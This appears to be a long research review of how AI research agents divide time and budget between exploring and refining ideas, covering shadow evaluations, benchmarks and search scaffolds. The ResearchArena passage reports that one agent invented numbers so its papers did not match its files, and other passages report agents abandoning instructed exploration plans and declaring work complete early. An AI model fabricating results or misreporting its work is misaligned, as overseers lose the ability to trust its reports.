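Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any point, hand work to subagents (copies of the model, each with its own context), and request reviews from a subagent and three outside AI tools. The agents initially had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated a weak reject, and included notes on what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues then gave them a sixth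 day.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help, and the authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents had trouble deciding which ideas to pursue and for how long.

### Leaving bold ideas too early

In earlier trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues did not let the agent start writing its paper until 48 hours had passed. The agent could start sooner if a subagent rated its exploration as sufficient.

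The gate did not solve the problem. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods but stopped after five, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and it ignored the other two. It also gave up its boldest claim, that trained traits would carry over to untrained behavior, when an early test found no effect. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left.

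One weakness of the gate is that it restricted only writing, so an agent could settle on an approach on the first afternoon and still comply by not writing until the third day. The exception also relied on a subagent, which may have been as easily satisfied as the agent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same runs, lists the short exploration as a failure to follow instructions. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents lost track of their instructions when the scaffold compacted the history, which would be a failure of memory. But the personality agent also abandoned its own plan right after a positive result, which looks more like a decision.

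Both agents began with their most ambitious idea. This is sensible under Weitzman's rule if that idea also has the highest reservation value, but the rule assumes that testing an idea reveals its value. These agents tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or written by the agent, and moved on to something less ambitious after each failure. If two of the detector agent's six approaches would have worked, and each had a 30% chance of passing its test, the agent would have missed both about half the time.

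In foraging terms, the agents left patches before learning how rich those patches were. The evidence for this error is stronger in the personality run than in the detector run. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, largely blamed small training sets for the agent's failure to produce the effects it was looking for, so a better test might have supported the bold claim. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the agent was apparently right to drop them. But it wrongly concluded from a few failures that no detector of this kind could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

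The personality agent had the resources to run stronger tests. It repeated its negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about seven GPU-hours each time. This was careful work, but it tested the less ambitious claim, and the agent had already dropped the bolder one on much weaker evidence.

### Staying with weak ideas too long

Once the agents had settled on weaker ideas, they hardly switched ideas again. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its reviewer returned a weak reject every time. Both agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have given the problem to a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

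The agent made the opposite foraging error by staying in a patch that no longer yielded anything. It had no score, but ten identical verdicts still amounted to a plateau, and a rational agent would have considered whether an eleventh revision was likely to do better. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't rule out that the AI reviewers would have rejected any paper. If so, their verdicts contained no information about whether to switch. The agents also relied too much on the one lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

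The personality agent made one late attempt at something new, a nine-hour test of another method on three GPUs during the extra day. The method clearly failed. Even if it had succeeded, the agent would have had less than a day to develop the result. The test would have been much more worthwhile at the start of the first week, when the agent had time to follow it up.

Counting switches over a whole run would hide both errors. The detector agent tried all six of its approaches on the first of six days, but its average of one a day seems reasonable. A general instruction to switch more often could make the agent spend less time on the weak idea, but it could also make it drop bold ideas even sooner.

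Both agents left most of their budget for model use unspent, although they had been told to use what was left and the money had no other use in the run. The personality agent spent just over a third of its budget and the detector agent about 40%. One of them declared its work complete seven hours before the original deadline. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing.

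Missing feedback is probably not the whole reason for this. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up the software for training and running AI models, a task with measurable results. Yet GPT-6 Astra used only 3 hours 36 minutes on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 3 hours 25 minutes. The weaker GLM-5.3 worked for almost five and a half hours and achieved slightly smaller speedups, so a longer run doesn't in itself show better judgment.

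### The same question with another agent

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and money limits, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problem. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed its draft, and the scaffold then restarted the agent.

| Run | Exploration | Budget for model use | Time used |
|---|---|---|---|
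| Personality, Opus 4.8 | Ended after 5 of 42 planned hours | Just over a third spent | Into the sixth day |
| Detector, Opus 4.8 | Six approaches rejected within 14 hours | About 40% spent | Into the sixth day |
| Detector, GPT-5.6 Sol | Continued until most of the money was gone | All spent | Just over two days |

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that this run reproduced the earlier failures. The research was weak in the same ways, with experiments that were too small and a paper that contributed nothing new, but GPT-5.6 Sol divided its effort quite differently. It spent most of its money moving between hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, enough for only a couple of drafts. Exploring for too long is the opposite of the problem that the 48-hour gate was meant to solve.

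The third run therefore weakens the claim that all such agents explore too briefly. It better fits the broader claim that agents plan poorly across several budgets at once. The Opus agents used up their time but not their money, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money with nearly a hundred hours left. The scaffold contributed to this difference by preventing GPT-5.6 Sol from stopping early and running it in a mode that coordinates several agents at once.

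### What caused the errors

The paper's many coauthors disagree about the cause. Their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity, myopia, epistemic lock-in (being unable to let go of a conclusion) and functional fixedness (seeing only the usual use of a thing). The main text refers to a lack of creative problem solving, which describes what the task needed but doesn't specify the mechanism.

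Myopia could explain both foraging errors in the Opus runs, since in each case the agent avoided long work with a delayed benefit. A strong test of a bold idea takes a day and may produce nothing, while dropping the idea takes no time. Later, adding a caveat takes a few minutes and answers a reviewer's complaint, while starting again would make the next draft worse before it made the paper better. But an agent that believed its weak tests were conclusive would have done the same, and it isn't clear from the logs which explanation is right.

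The scaffold may also have contributed to the failures. It required each agent to produce a paper and gave it no way to report failure, so a paper about negative results was a natural fallback. A bug forced the scaffold to restart the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, and each restart removed some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, since the run with fewer of them failed in the same ways. Before the runs, they had asked twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. An expert in a Nature news report, available in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), thought that a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems.

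The evidence comes from two papers and five runs, including two trial runs without extended reasoning. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have judged them more harshly. They graded the finished papers, and the account of how the agents used their time comes from Kirgis and colleagues' reading of the logs. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check that interpretation.

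Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote follow-ups to scientists' papers. The scientists judged the follow-ups to their own work, and their comments included 133 criticisms about major weaknesses. The newer models' research therefore still had serious flaws, but a paper's quality is weak evidence of how the model that wrote it divided its time.

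A more direct test would be to run a properly powered experiment on each idea that agents dropped in their first hours. If many of the ideas worked, the agents gave up on them too early. If nearly all failed, the early tests were good enough, and the agents' main error was that they then stopped looking for new ones.

### Experiments that take half a year

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) studied slow feedback in a simulation whose payoffs they could calculate. Their agents ran four greenhouse compartments for one year. Each crop took 180 days, so each compartment could grow about two. For each crop, the agent chose six settings, such as the day temperature and the hours of extra light, and could not change them once the crop was growing. It could read sensors during the season but learned a crop's profit only at harvest. At the end of the year it recommended one combination of settings,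 which the simulator scored using weather from three other years.

Ding and Feng tested three inexpensive models on 48 sites, each with different plants, buildings and prices. For comparison, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The table shows the average profit in euros per square metre for agents that could read the sensors.

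| Method | Before any experiments | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Bayesian program started from a standard grower's setting, worth 29.34, and used a statistical model fitted to earlier simulated crops, while the agents had neither. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain version of the program without this knowledge ended 7.30 below the standard setting, whereas the language models later ended between 1.32 below it and slightly above it. Still, the informed program gained 4.28 over its starting point, and the models gained only 1.27 to 2.65, although they started lower and had more room to improve.

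In one example, DeepSeek planted two compartments with the same settings and left the other two empty for the first 180 days. It used the empty pair to try one policy with more light, heat and carbon dioxide and another with less. Both did worse, so it recommended its original settings. After a year it had compared only three policies. It could have tried more, without giving up any time on the first, by using the empty compartments from the start.

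The models nearly always waited for the first crops to finish before planting anything new. In 94 to 100% of the campaigns with sensor access, depending on the model, sensor readings could not have influenced the next planting. Waiting for the harvest may have been a reasonable choice that did little harm, because the early readings seem to have added little. The Bayesian program did plant two compartments in mid-season, using a tool that predicts final profit from sensor readings, and it did no better with the readings than without them.

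Ding and Feng also tested whether the agents had misread their results. They gave 64 sets of evidence from finished campaigns to each language model and to the Bayesian program's selection step, and had each recommend settings. None did significantly better on average than the method that had collected the evidence. The models' losses therefore came mainly from where they started and which policies they tried.

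These were low-cost models, one with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones might plan the year better. The gap also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchanged through the side walls on 16 sites, DeepSeek's shortfall dropped from 5.23 to 2.19, and MiMo caught up with the Bayesian program.

### Where the hours go

Two shadow evaluations are too few to show how agents usually spend their time. For a larger sample, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ResearchArena, a minimal scaffold described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* In it, an agent receives a broad computer science topic, chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Three agents each attempted 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers. Zhang and colleagues checked the papers against the code and logs and judged that none was good enough for a leading conference.

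They called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too narrow for its claims, for example if the agent used one small dataset when readers would expect several.

| Agent | Average time per paper | Experiments planned | Underpowered papers | Papers that departed from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 13.0 hours | 10.6 | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 6.8 hours | 5.7 | 41% | 21% |
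| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.1 hours | 13.2 | 82% | 33% |

Weak tests were thus common well beyond the two shadow evaluations. The agents that spent more time produced fewer underpowered papers, but with only three agents, each using a different model, we can't tell whether the extra time was the reason. Kimi planned the most experiments and spent the least time. In 77% of its papers, the reported results or methods did not match the files. In some cases it had invented the numbers, so it learned nothing from them about whether its idea was worth more effort.

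Giving Codex more computing power did not raise its papers' review scores. Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight topics that needed GPUs, giving Codex eight fast GPUs instead of one slower one, and the average score went from about 4.5 to 4.3 out of 10. They conclude that the design of the experiments was the limiting factor. The lack of improvement is unsurprising if Codex still planned only about six experiments for each paper. An agent with a more ambitious plan might still benefit from the extra power.

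All three agents spent 67% to 83% of their time on experiments and only 3% to 8% on reviewing and revising their own work. By the agents' own scores, revising often helped. When Claude Code revised its experiments, its score rose in 88% of rounds, by 2.2 points on average. When it revised the text of a paper, the score rose in 43% of rounds and fell in 23%, with no average gain. An agent's scores for its own work are weak evidence, and the scaffold allowed at most three rounds of revision at each stage. But if these scores are roughly right, the detector agent in the shadow evaluation would probably have gained more from improving its experiments than from more rounds of adding caveats.

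## Choosing between greedy and broader search

A greedy loop puts every experiment into improving a single version, while a broader search keeps several versions and can return to any of them, which leaves fewer experiments for each. A scaffold can make an agent explore more without improving its results. Yan and colleagues found that one model changed its approach about six times as often in a tree-search scaffold as in a plain coding agent, but its scores were no better on average.

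### What each scaffold builds on next

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent as a search through versions of a program. A selection rule picks the version to work on next, and an operator specifies what the model does with it, such as improving it or fixing a bug. The selection rule largely determines how much of the budget each approach receives.

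A greedy loop always picks the current best program, while parallel chains divide the budget in advance. In the AI Scientist v1, an early system for automated research, the agent lists ideas at the start and works through them one at a time, with a limit on the runs and repairs for each. The results of one idea don't affect the next, so a hopeless idea can use as many experiments as a promising one.

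A tree search stores earlier versions so that later experiments can branch from them. The best-first rule picks the version with the highest score, which is nearly greedy. AIDE, a tree-search agent for machine learning, first writes several independent drafts. It then keeps improving the best working version, except that with a set probability it tries to repair one that crashed. Toledo and colleagues classify it as greedy search, and most of its breadth comes from the first drafts. The AI Scientist v2 also picks the best version first, but divides its budget into four stages: 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning, 50% for "creative research" and 20% for removing parts to see which ones matter. It also adds a journal of past successes and failures to the model's instructions.

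Monte Carlo tree search, which AIRA uses, gives extra credit to versions it has rarely visited. A common form of the rule picks the version with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of the version and its descendants, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one version averages 0.8 after 20 visits and its only sibling averages 0.6 after two. With c = 0.5, their values are about 1.00 and 1.22, so the search returns to the weaker one. Averaging has a drawback in research, where only the best result counts. One excellent descendant among many failures barely raises Q.

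Evolutionary scaffolds, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keep a population of programs and ask the model to modify or combine them. OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, divides its population into islands. Each island sorts its programs into a grid of 25 cells by code length and by how much they differ from other programs, and keeps only the best program in each cell. OpenEvolve takes 70% of parents from an archive of the best programs, 20% at random from an island, and 10% from an island by a draw that favors better programs. Good programs occasionally move to neighboring islands.

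A single number can also set how greedily a search selects from a population of programs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ranks N programs from best (r = 1) to worst and picks each with a probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T). As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the best program approaches 1. *AIRA2* used T = 0.2. In a population of ten, this gives the best program 45% of the picks and the bottom five a combined 2%. In a population of 100, the best program gets 6%, so the same setting spreads effort more widely as the population grows during a run.

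### Six scaffolds with one model

Comparisons of scaffolds are often hard to interpret because the scaffolds also use different models, code editors or tools. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) eliminated these differences by running six scaffolds with the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same editor, and with extras such as literature search and paper writing removed.

The benchmark has 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. In each task, the agent starts with a working program from a public repository and tries to improve its score. A run has 100 steps, and each step is one execution of the validation command, which takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU. Thinking longer between steps doesn't count toward the step limit. Each scaffold attempted each task three times, for 324 runs. The agent saw only validation scores, and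 the final result is the score of the best-validated version on separate test data.

Zou and colleagues measured improvement over the starting program as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores. An increase in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 0.10, and a decrease counts as zero. For the three tasks with no worst possible score, they measured improvement as a share of the starting program's error.

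| Scaffold | Structure | Average improvement | First improvement | Gain from second half of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | Step 16 | 30% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy loop | 0.192 | Step 9 | 19% |
| AIDE | Best-first tree search | 0.178 | Step 11 | 12% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 | Step 15 | 22% |
| AI Scientist v1 | Parallel chains | 0.132 | Step 13 | 11% |
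| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | Step 16 | 32% |

The simplest scaffold, a greedy loop, practically tied with one of the most elaborate, the AI Scientist v2. It did better on nine tasks, worse on eight and the same on one. However, these averages are very uncertain. Each scaffold's results have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across tasks, mainly because some tasks have much more room for improvement than others. Comparing the two leaders task by task removes most of that variation, but the difference still has a standard error of about 0.015, so a real advantage of 0.02 for either one could easily have gone unnoticed.

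The greedy loop's lead over the lower-scoring scaffolds also depends heavily on one task, making an image classifier leak less information about its training data. On that task, the greedy loop scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve scored 0.032. Without it, their averages would be 0.169 and 0.158, so this one task accounts for nearly three quarters of the greedy loop's lead over OpenEvolve. The result is therefore weak evidence for the exact ranking, though it is good evidence that a complex scaffold doesn't guarantee success.

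The length of the run probably matters too. The greedy loop found improvements earlier, while the AI Scientist v2's tree search made more of its progress after step 50. The greedy loop would probably have been ahead with half the budget, and the tree search might have been ahead with 300 steps. Zou and colleagues also tried other models, but only in the greedy loop, so we don't know whether the tie would hold with a stronger model.

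### Distance, direction and diversity

Zou and colleagues studied how the agents explored by using GraphCodeBERT, a model that turns a program into a list of numbers called an embedding. Programs with a similar structure should get similar embeddings. Each run becomes a set of points, which they described with four measures.

- Reach is the largest distance between the starting program and any later version.
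- Spread is the average distance of the versions from their own average position.
- Uniqueness is the number of clusters of similar versions, divided by the number of valid versions.
- Effective dimension is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the points along one independent direction. It is 1 if all the points lie on a line. With two directions, it is 2 if their variances are equal, but only 1.2 if one variance is nine times the other.

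The table gives the averages for three scaffolds. The last two columns show each measure's rank correlation (from −1 to 1) with the final improvement across all 324 runs, and the p-value of that correlation.

| Measure | Greedy loop | AI Scientist v2 | OpenEvolve | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 110.6 | 139.6 | 42.4 | +0.115 | 0.039 |
| Spread | 23.4 | 28.4 | 10.9 | +0.094 | 0.091 |
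| Uniqueness | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.080 | +0.012 | 0.823 |
| Effective dimension | 1.71 | 1.45 | 3.72 | −0.140 | 0.011 |

A scaffold that keeps many versions doesn't necessarily explore widely. OpenEvolve produced the most clusters for its number of versions but stayed closest to the starting program, while the greedy loop moved more than twice as far from it. A greedy loop restricts which changes survive, but a series of small successes can still take it far from the starting program. The model's habits also showed in every scaffold. In a sample of edits labelled by an annotator, most edits in each of the six scaffolds changed the training recipe, such as the loss function or the optimizer. The AI Scientist v2 changed the architecture more often than the others.

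Zou and colleagues conclude that successful agents explore far and in few directions, and that the diversity of solutions makes no difference. The evidence for distance and direction is weak. A correlation of −0.140 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks. They tested twelve measures, so one or two with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could be due to chance. When they divided the tasks into two groups of nine, neither reach nor effective dimension correlated significantly with results in either group.

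Uniqueness had no significant correlation in either group, so the null result for diversity is more consistent. But the scaffolds didn't differ much in uniqueness. Judging by the averages, a typical run produced only about three to seven clusters in roughly 80 valid versions, so the comparison can't show what would happen with twenty. Clusters of similar code are also a poor measure of how many distinct approaches a run tried. In the power-grid task of Zhong and colleagues, the crucial idea was a different training objective, which might take only a few lines of code and barely change the embedding.

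Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with an earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench*. They compared three agents on eight tasks and recommended broad exploration. The AI Scientist v1 did best, and on five tasks better runs tended to have higher spread, which they then called exploration diversity. But the narrow agent, Claude Code, ran on a different model from the other two and completed only 7% of its steps on average, often because it decided to stop. The 2026 study fixed both problems, and the AI Scientist v1 then finished level with AIRA at the bottom.

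### Many small gains or a few large ones

Zou and colleagues propose that the best scaffold depends on how easy it is to find improvements. A greedy loop can accumulate improvements quickly when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when few do, because it discards every new approach that doesn't immediately beat the old one.

A calculation shows why this could be true. Suppose each small change has a 20% chance of adding 0.01 to the score, and the gains add up. A greedy loop with 100 steps gains 0.20 on average. If the agent instead divides the steps among three branches, the best branch gains about 0.085 on average. Now suppose small changes are useless, but 30% of approaches gain 0.20 after about 33 steps of work. An agent that spends all its steps on one approach gains 0.06 on average, while an agent that tries three approaches and keeps the best gains 0.13.

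To test the idea on their data, Zou and colleagues calculated an "opportunity density" for each task and divided the tasks at the median.

| Scaffold | Nine high-density tasks | Nine low-density tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AIDE | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | 0.219 | 0.044 |

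The greedy loop came first in one group and fifth of six in the other, as the hypothesis predicts. However, Zou and colleagues calculated density after the experiment, from the same runs whose results they wanted to explain. For each run, they added up the improvements of all versions that beat the starting program, then divided by the total distance of those versions from the start. They left out versions that didn't beat it. The measure therefore shows how large the gains were for a given distance, while the hypothesis is about how often changes succeed. A task where only one change in a hundred worked could still have a high density if that change helped a lot.

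The difference in the low-density group also comes almost entirely from two tasks. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.245 on recognizing digits with misleading colors, where the greedy loop scored 0.067, and 0.113 on learning from unlabelled images, where the greedy loop scored 0.003. Both averaged about 0.035 on the other seven tasks. So broader search sometimes helped a lot where the greedy loop made little progress, but not reliably.

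Early success also needs careful interpretation as a measure. Zou and colleagues averaged the best score so far over all 100 steps, and this average had a correlation of 0.784 with the final result. Part of the correlation is true by definition, since the best score so far never falls and the average includes the end of the run. They acknowledge this overlap but argue that it can't explain such a high figure. Differences between tasks could explain it, however, because a task that allows large gains raises both the average and the final result.

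The step at which a run first beat the starting program overlaps less with the final result. Runs that beat it sooner tended to finish higher (correlation −0.291), but this came from the high-density tasks, where the correlation was −0.437. On the low-density tasks, the correlation was practically zero, and better runs tended to make more of their gains in the second half. An agent that has found nothing by step 20 therefore shouldn't conclude that its run will fail.

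### Switching after a plateau

Zou and colleagues also built a scaffold, AdaptiveSearch, to test their hypothesis. It starts as a greedy loop and switches to a broader search when progress stalls.

1. The agent works in an ordinary greedy loop, and the scaffold records the best validation improvement after each step.
2. From step 51, the scaffold checks the average gain per step over the last 50 steps. If this is 0.0005 or less, meaning a total gain of at most 0.025, the greedy phase ends for good.
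3. The scaffold starts up to three branches from the best versions found so far, or fewer if 30 or fewer steps remain. With three or fewer steps left, it doesn't switch at all.
4. The branches take turns, and each is a greedy loop of its own. The first idea in each must use a different mechanism from the others, so a new learning rate isn't enough.
5. If a branch stalls close to the starting program, the scaffold asks for deeper changes. If it stalls while moving in many directions, the scaffold tells the agent to return to the most recent successful one.

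AdaptiveSearch had the highest average improvement of the seven scaffolds, at 0.208. It scored 0.345 on the high-density tasks, about the same as the greedy loop, and 0.071 on the low-density tasks, about twice the greedy loop's score. We would expect this from a scaffold that copies the greedy loop until it stalls and then switches to a better strategy.

The overall lead over the AI Scientist v2 is only 0.015, about the standard error of the earlier comparison between the two leaders, so it could be luck. The scaffold also judged whether a branch had stayed close to the start by using the largest distance that any of the 324 earlier runs had reached on the same task, an advantage that an agent facing a new problem would not have. AdaptiveSearch also requires branches to differ and gives advice on direction, so its score doesn't show how much the switch itself helped.

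The trigger resembles Charnov's rule for leaving a patch, but its threshold doesn't depend on how good the alternatives are. The threshold is 0.0005 per step on every task, about a quarter of the greedy loop's average gain of 0.0019. On one image-recognition task, no run of the original six scaffolds improved the test score by more than 0.015. A greedy loop on that task will nearly always fall short of the required 0.025 gain and switch at the first opportunity, even if it is making steady progress for that task.

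A better threshold would depend on the expected gain from the alternative. Suppose a new approach takes ten steps and has a 20% chance of adding 0.10. Its expected gain is 0.002 per step, so the agent should switch once refinement gains less than that, which is four times the trigger's current threshold. If the chance is only 2%, the expected gain is 0.0002 per step, and the trigger makes the agent switch too early.

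The 50-step window also makes the scaffold slow to react. If the agent gains 0.10 at step 10 and nothing afterwards, the scaffold switches only after step 60, leaving 40 steps for three branches. A shorter window would leave more time but, as Chandran and colleagues found at Amazon, would also make the scaffold more sensitive to noise.

### When the score misleads the search

All of these rules depend on scores, which can misstate how good a version is or how much it could be improved. Suppose 50 versions are equally good, but each score includes random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will be about 0.022 too high on average. If the agent then finds a version that is truly 0.015 better, a greedy loop will reject it more than three times out of four. A best-first tree search will also keep returning to the overrated version.

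Such errors can hide the benefits of broader search. Toledo and colleagues tested greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search on past Kaggle competitions and found that AIDE's operators limited its performance more than its selection rule did. With improved operators, their best combination won medals in 47.7% of attempts, up from the previous best of 39.6%. If the agents could have chosen their final version by its true test score, they would have won medals in another 9 to 13% of attempts.

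Hambardzumyan and colleagues made the scores more reliable by testing every version on the same hidden data. Their agents beat 71.8% of human competitors on average after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When the agents measured their own progress, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%, so the two extra days brought no benefit. If the score is this unreliable, improving the measurement may be a better use of the budget than refinement or exploration.

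They also compared their evolving population with eight agents that started from scratch after every submission. These agents reached 64.0% after 24 hours but only 65.2% after 72. They never refined a submitted solution, while the population mostly built on its best programs, so the result is evidence for building on earlier work as much as for breadth.

The benefit of a broader search also takes time to appear. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared eight parallel agents with one agent that used the same total GPU time. The eight were slightly behind at first, probably because they were creating a varied population. They were 3.1 points ahead after 24 GPU-hours, which is within the margin of error, and 7.5 points ahead after 144. An agent with a small budget may therefore do better with a narrow search, even on a problem where a broader search would do better with a larger budget.

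An accurate score can also be a poor guide to how much a version could improve. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, give the example of an untuned transformer that scores below an older kind of network but would beat it after tuning. An agent that chose by score would keep improving the older network. In Weitzman's terms, it would be using a version's current score in place of its reservation value.

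In the ARTS scaffold, a reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier versions and judges whether a bad result came from the idea or from its implementation. It then chooses which version to develop, and a separate model writes the code. ARTS did better than the leading alternatives on 16 of 22 tasks. In one task, an agent learns to find its way through mazes, and the best known solution uses a network with memory. Scaffolds with score-based rules proposed this idea but dropped it after unstable early results. ARTS went back to it and scored 51.2, compared with 46.8 for a linear search, 45.4 for MLEvolve and 36.4 for AIRA.

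Juneja and colleagues also gave ARTS time to study the data and a method for making proposals more varied, so the better choice of versions may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the maze task shows how a scaffold could keep several versions but abandon the best approach too early.

### When refining one approach is rational

A broader search is useful only if the model can propose substantially different changes. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this by comparing a greedy loop with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a dead end. The probability of accepting a worse version is exp(change in score / T), where T decreases during the run. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the changes, and each method ran three times on each task.

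The greedy loop averaged 95.9% accuracy after about three rounds of writing rules for diagnosing breast cancer, and annealing averaged 94.1% after about seven. Both methods scored 0.931 when tuning twelve settings of a program that predicts incomes, but the greedy loop needed about 13 trials and annealing about 28. Three parallel agents with different instructions also scored 0.931, after about 33 trials.

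Li's explanation is that the model's proposals all fell in one small region with a single peak, so there was no dead end to escape and accepting worse versions only wasted trials. But keeping to such a small region can also be a weakness. On the income task, a standard search algorithm found an unusual combination of settings, in a region where no agent looked, that was at least as good as anything the agents found. The greedy loop did as well as the alternatives partly because they also missed that region.

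Greedy search could also fail on these small tasks. When Li had agents tune an image classifier, two of three greedy runs reached 85.8% accuracy with identical settings. The third kept the original optimizer and finished at 84.1%, slightly below its starting accuracy.

These results are consistent with the optimal stopping rule that refining an approach is rational as long as it gains more per step than a new approach is expected to. This is often true early in a run, near the end, and when the only plausible alternatives are variations on the same idea.

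The greedy loop's good results therefore suggest that a long period of refinement is not necessarily a mistake. An agent still gaining 0.002 per step after 60 steps may well be right to continue. Continuing is much harder to justify if the agent has gained nothing for 50 steps, has 40 left, and could test a promising alternative in 10, although a strict greedy loop may not allow it to switch.

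## Splitting the budget and clearing the history

A scaffold can divide the budget among several copies of an agent, or clear the agent's history so that it looks at its own files afresh. Neither method depends on the agent leaving its approach by itself. In toy searches, parallel threads and periodic summaries both helped agents that committed too early. Cai and colleagues first measured how much separate runs of the same agent differ, then tried the two methods together on runs that lasted up to several days.

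### Idea basins

One of the tasks was p171, an optimization problem from a programming contest. Eight runs had the same model, instructions and budget of about $100, but their final best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs plateaued for long periods at different scores, and the gaps between them stayed wide after much more spending. On another contest problem, AHC014, the scores ranged from 7.8 to 59.8.

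A run could score low because it used a weak approach or because it carried out a good one badly. To see which approaches the runs had used, Cai and colleagues mapped the solutions for each of five tasks.

1. They took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run and dropped exact duplicates.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a full description of how it works, including every numerical setting but leaving out variable names, comments and layout. Two programs edited from a common ancestor can look alike and work quite differently.
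3. The same model compared the descriptions in threes and judged which were closest in approach. Each map used about 6,000 of these judgments.
4. An algorithm placed the submissions as points on a flat map so that the distances agreed with as many judgments as possible.

Within a run, later submissions mostly stayed close to earlier ones. The idea basins are the regions where runs stayed, and p171 had five.

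To check the maps, Cai and colleagues held back a fifth of the judgments and used the distances to predict them. The predictions were right 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for a rule based only on which run each submission came from. Predictions from a second method of drawing the maps were right 83% of the time, and its maps looked similar but had blurrier edges.

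These checks show that a flat map can represent the model's judgments well, but they don't test the judgments themselves. The borders between basins also depend partly on the method, since the clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of points into groups. On a job-scheduling task, the basins overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues drew no conclusions from that map. The link between basin and score is clearest on AHC014, where the two best runs shared one basin and all the others were in another.

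A basin is roughly a patch that the forager hardly ever leaves. Staying in one isn't necessarily irrational for a single agent, because an agent stuck at 68 couldn't know that another run would reach 100. But whoever pays for the runs can know that they vary this much and plan for it.

### How fork-and-flush divides a run

The method is called fork-and-flush. Forking copies the agent's folder so that several agents can continue from the same point, and flushing clears the chat history while keeping the files.

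1. Four agents start from empty folders, each with about 6% of the total budget.
2. The scaffold keeps the one with the highest score, now the leader, and discards the other three.
3. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of its budget.
4. The scaffold makes four copies of the leader's folder and starts an agent with an empty history in each. Each again gets about 6%.
5. The best of these becomes the new leader and works alone until 66% of the budget is gone, when the scaffold repeats the fourth step. The last leader spends what remains.

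Three rounds of four probes at 6% each use 72% of the budget, leaving 28% for the leaders to work alone. The scaffold keeps the probes that used 18% of the budget and discards those that used the other 54%. About 46% of the budget therefore goes into the final solution, compared with 25% when four separate runs share the budget and 100% for a single run. Discarding more than half the effort makes sense only if choosing among probes gains more than the extra refinement would have.

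Forking at fixed times also avoids having to judge when an approach is exhausted. Cai and colleagues first tried forking whenever progress stalled, but 15 of 25 such runs used up their budget before the scaffold detected a stall, because even tiny improvements reset the stall timer. A fixed schedule could interrupt an agent that is doing well, but this does little harm because any of the four branches can continue the old approach.

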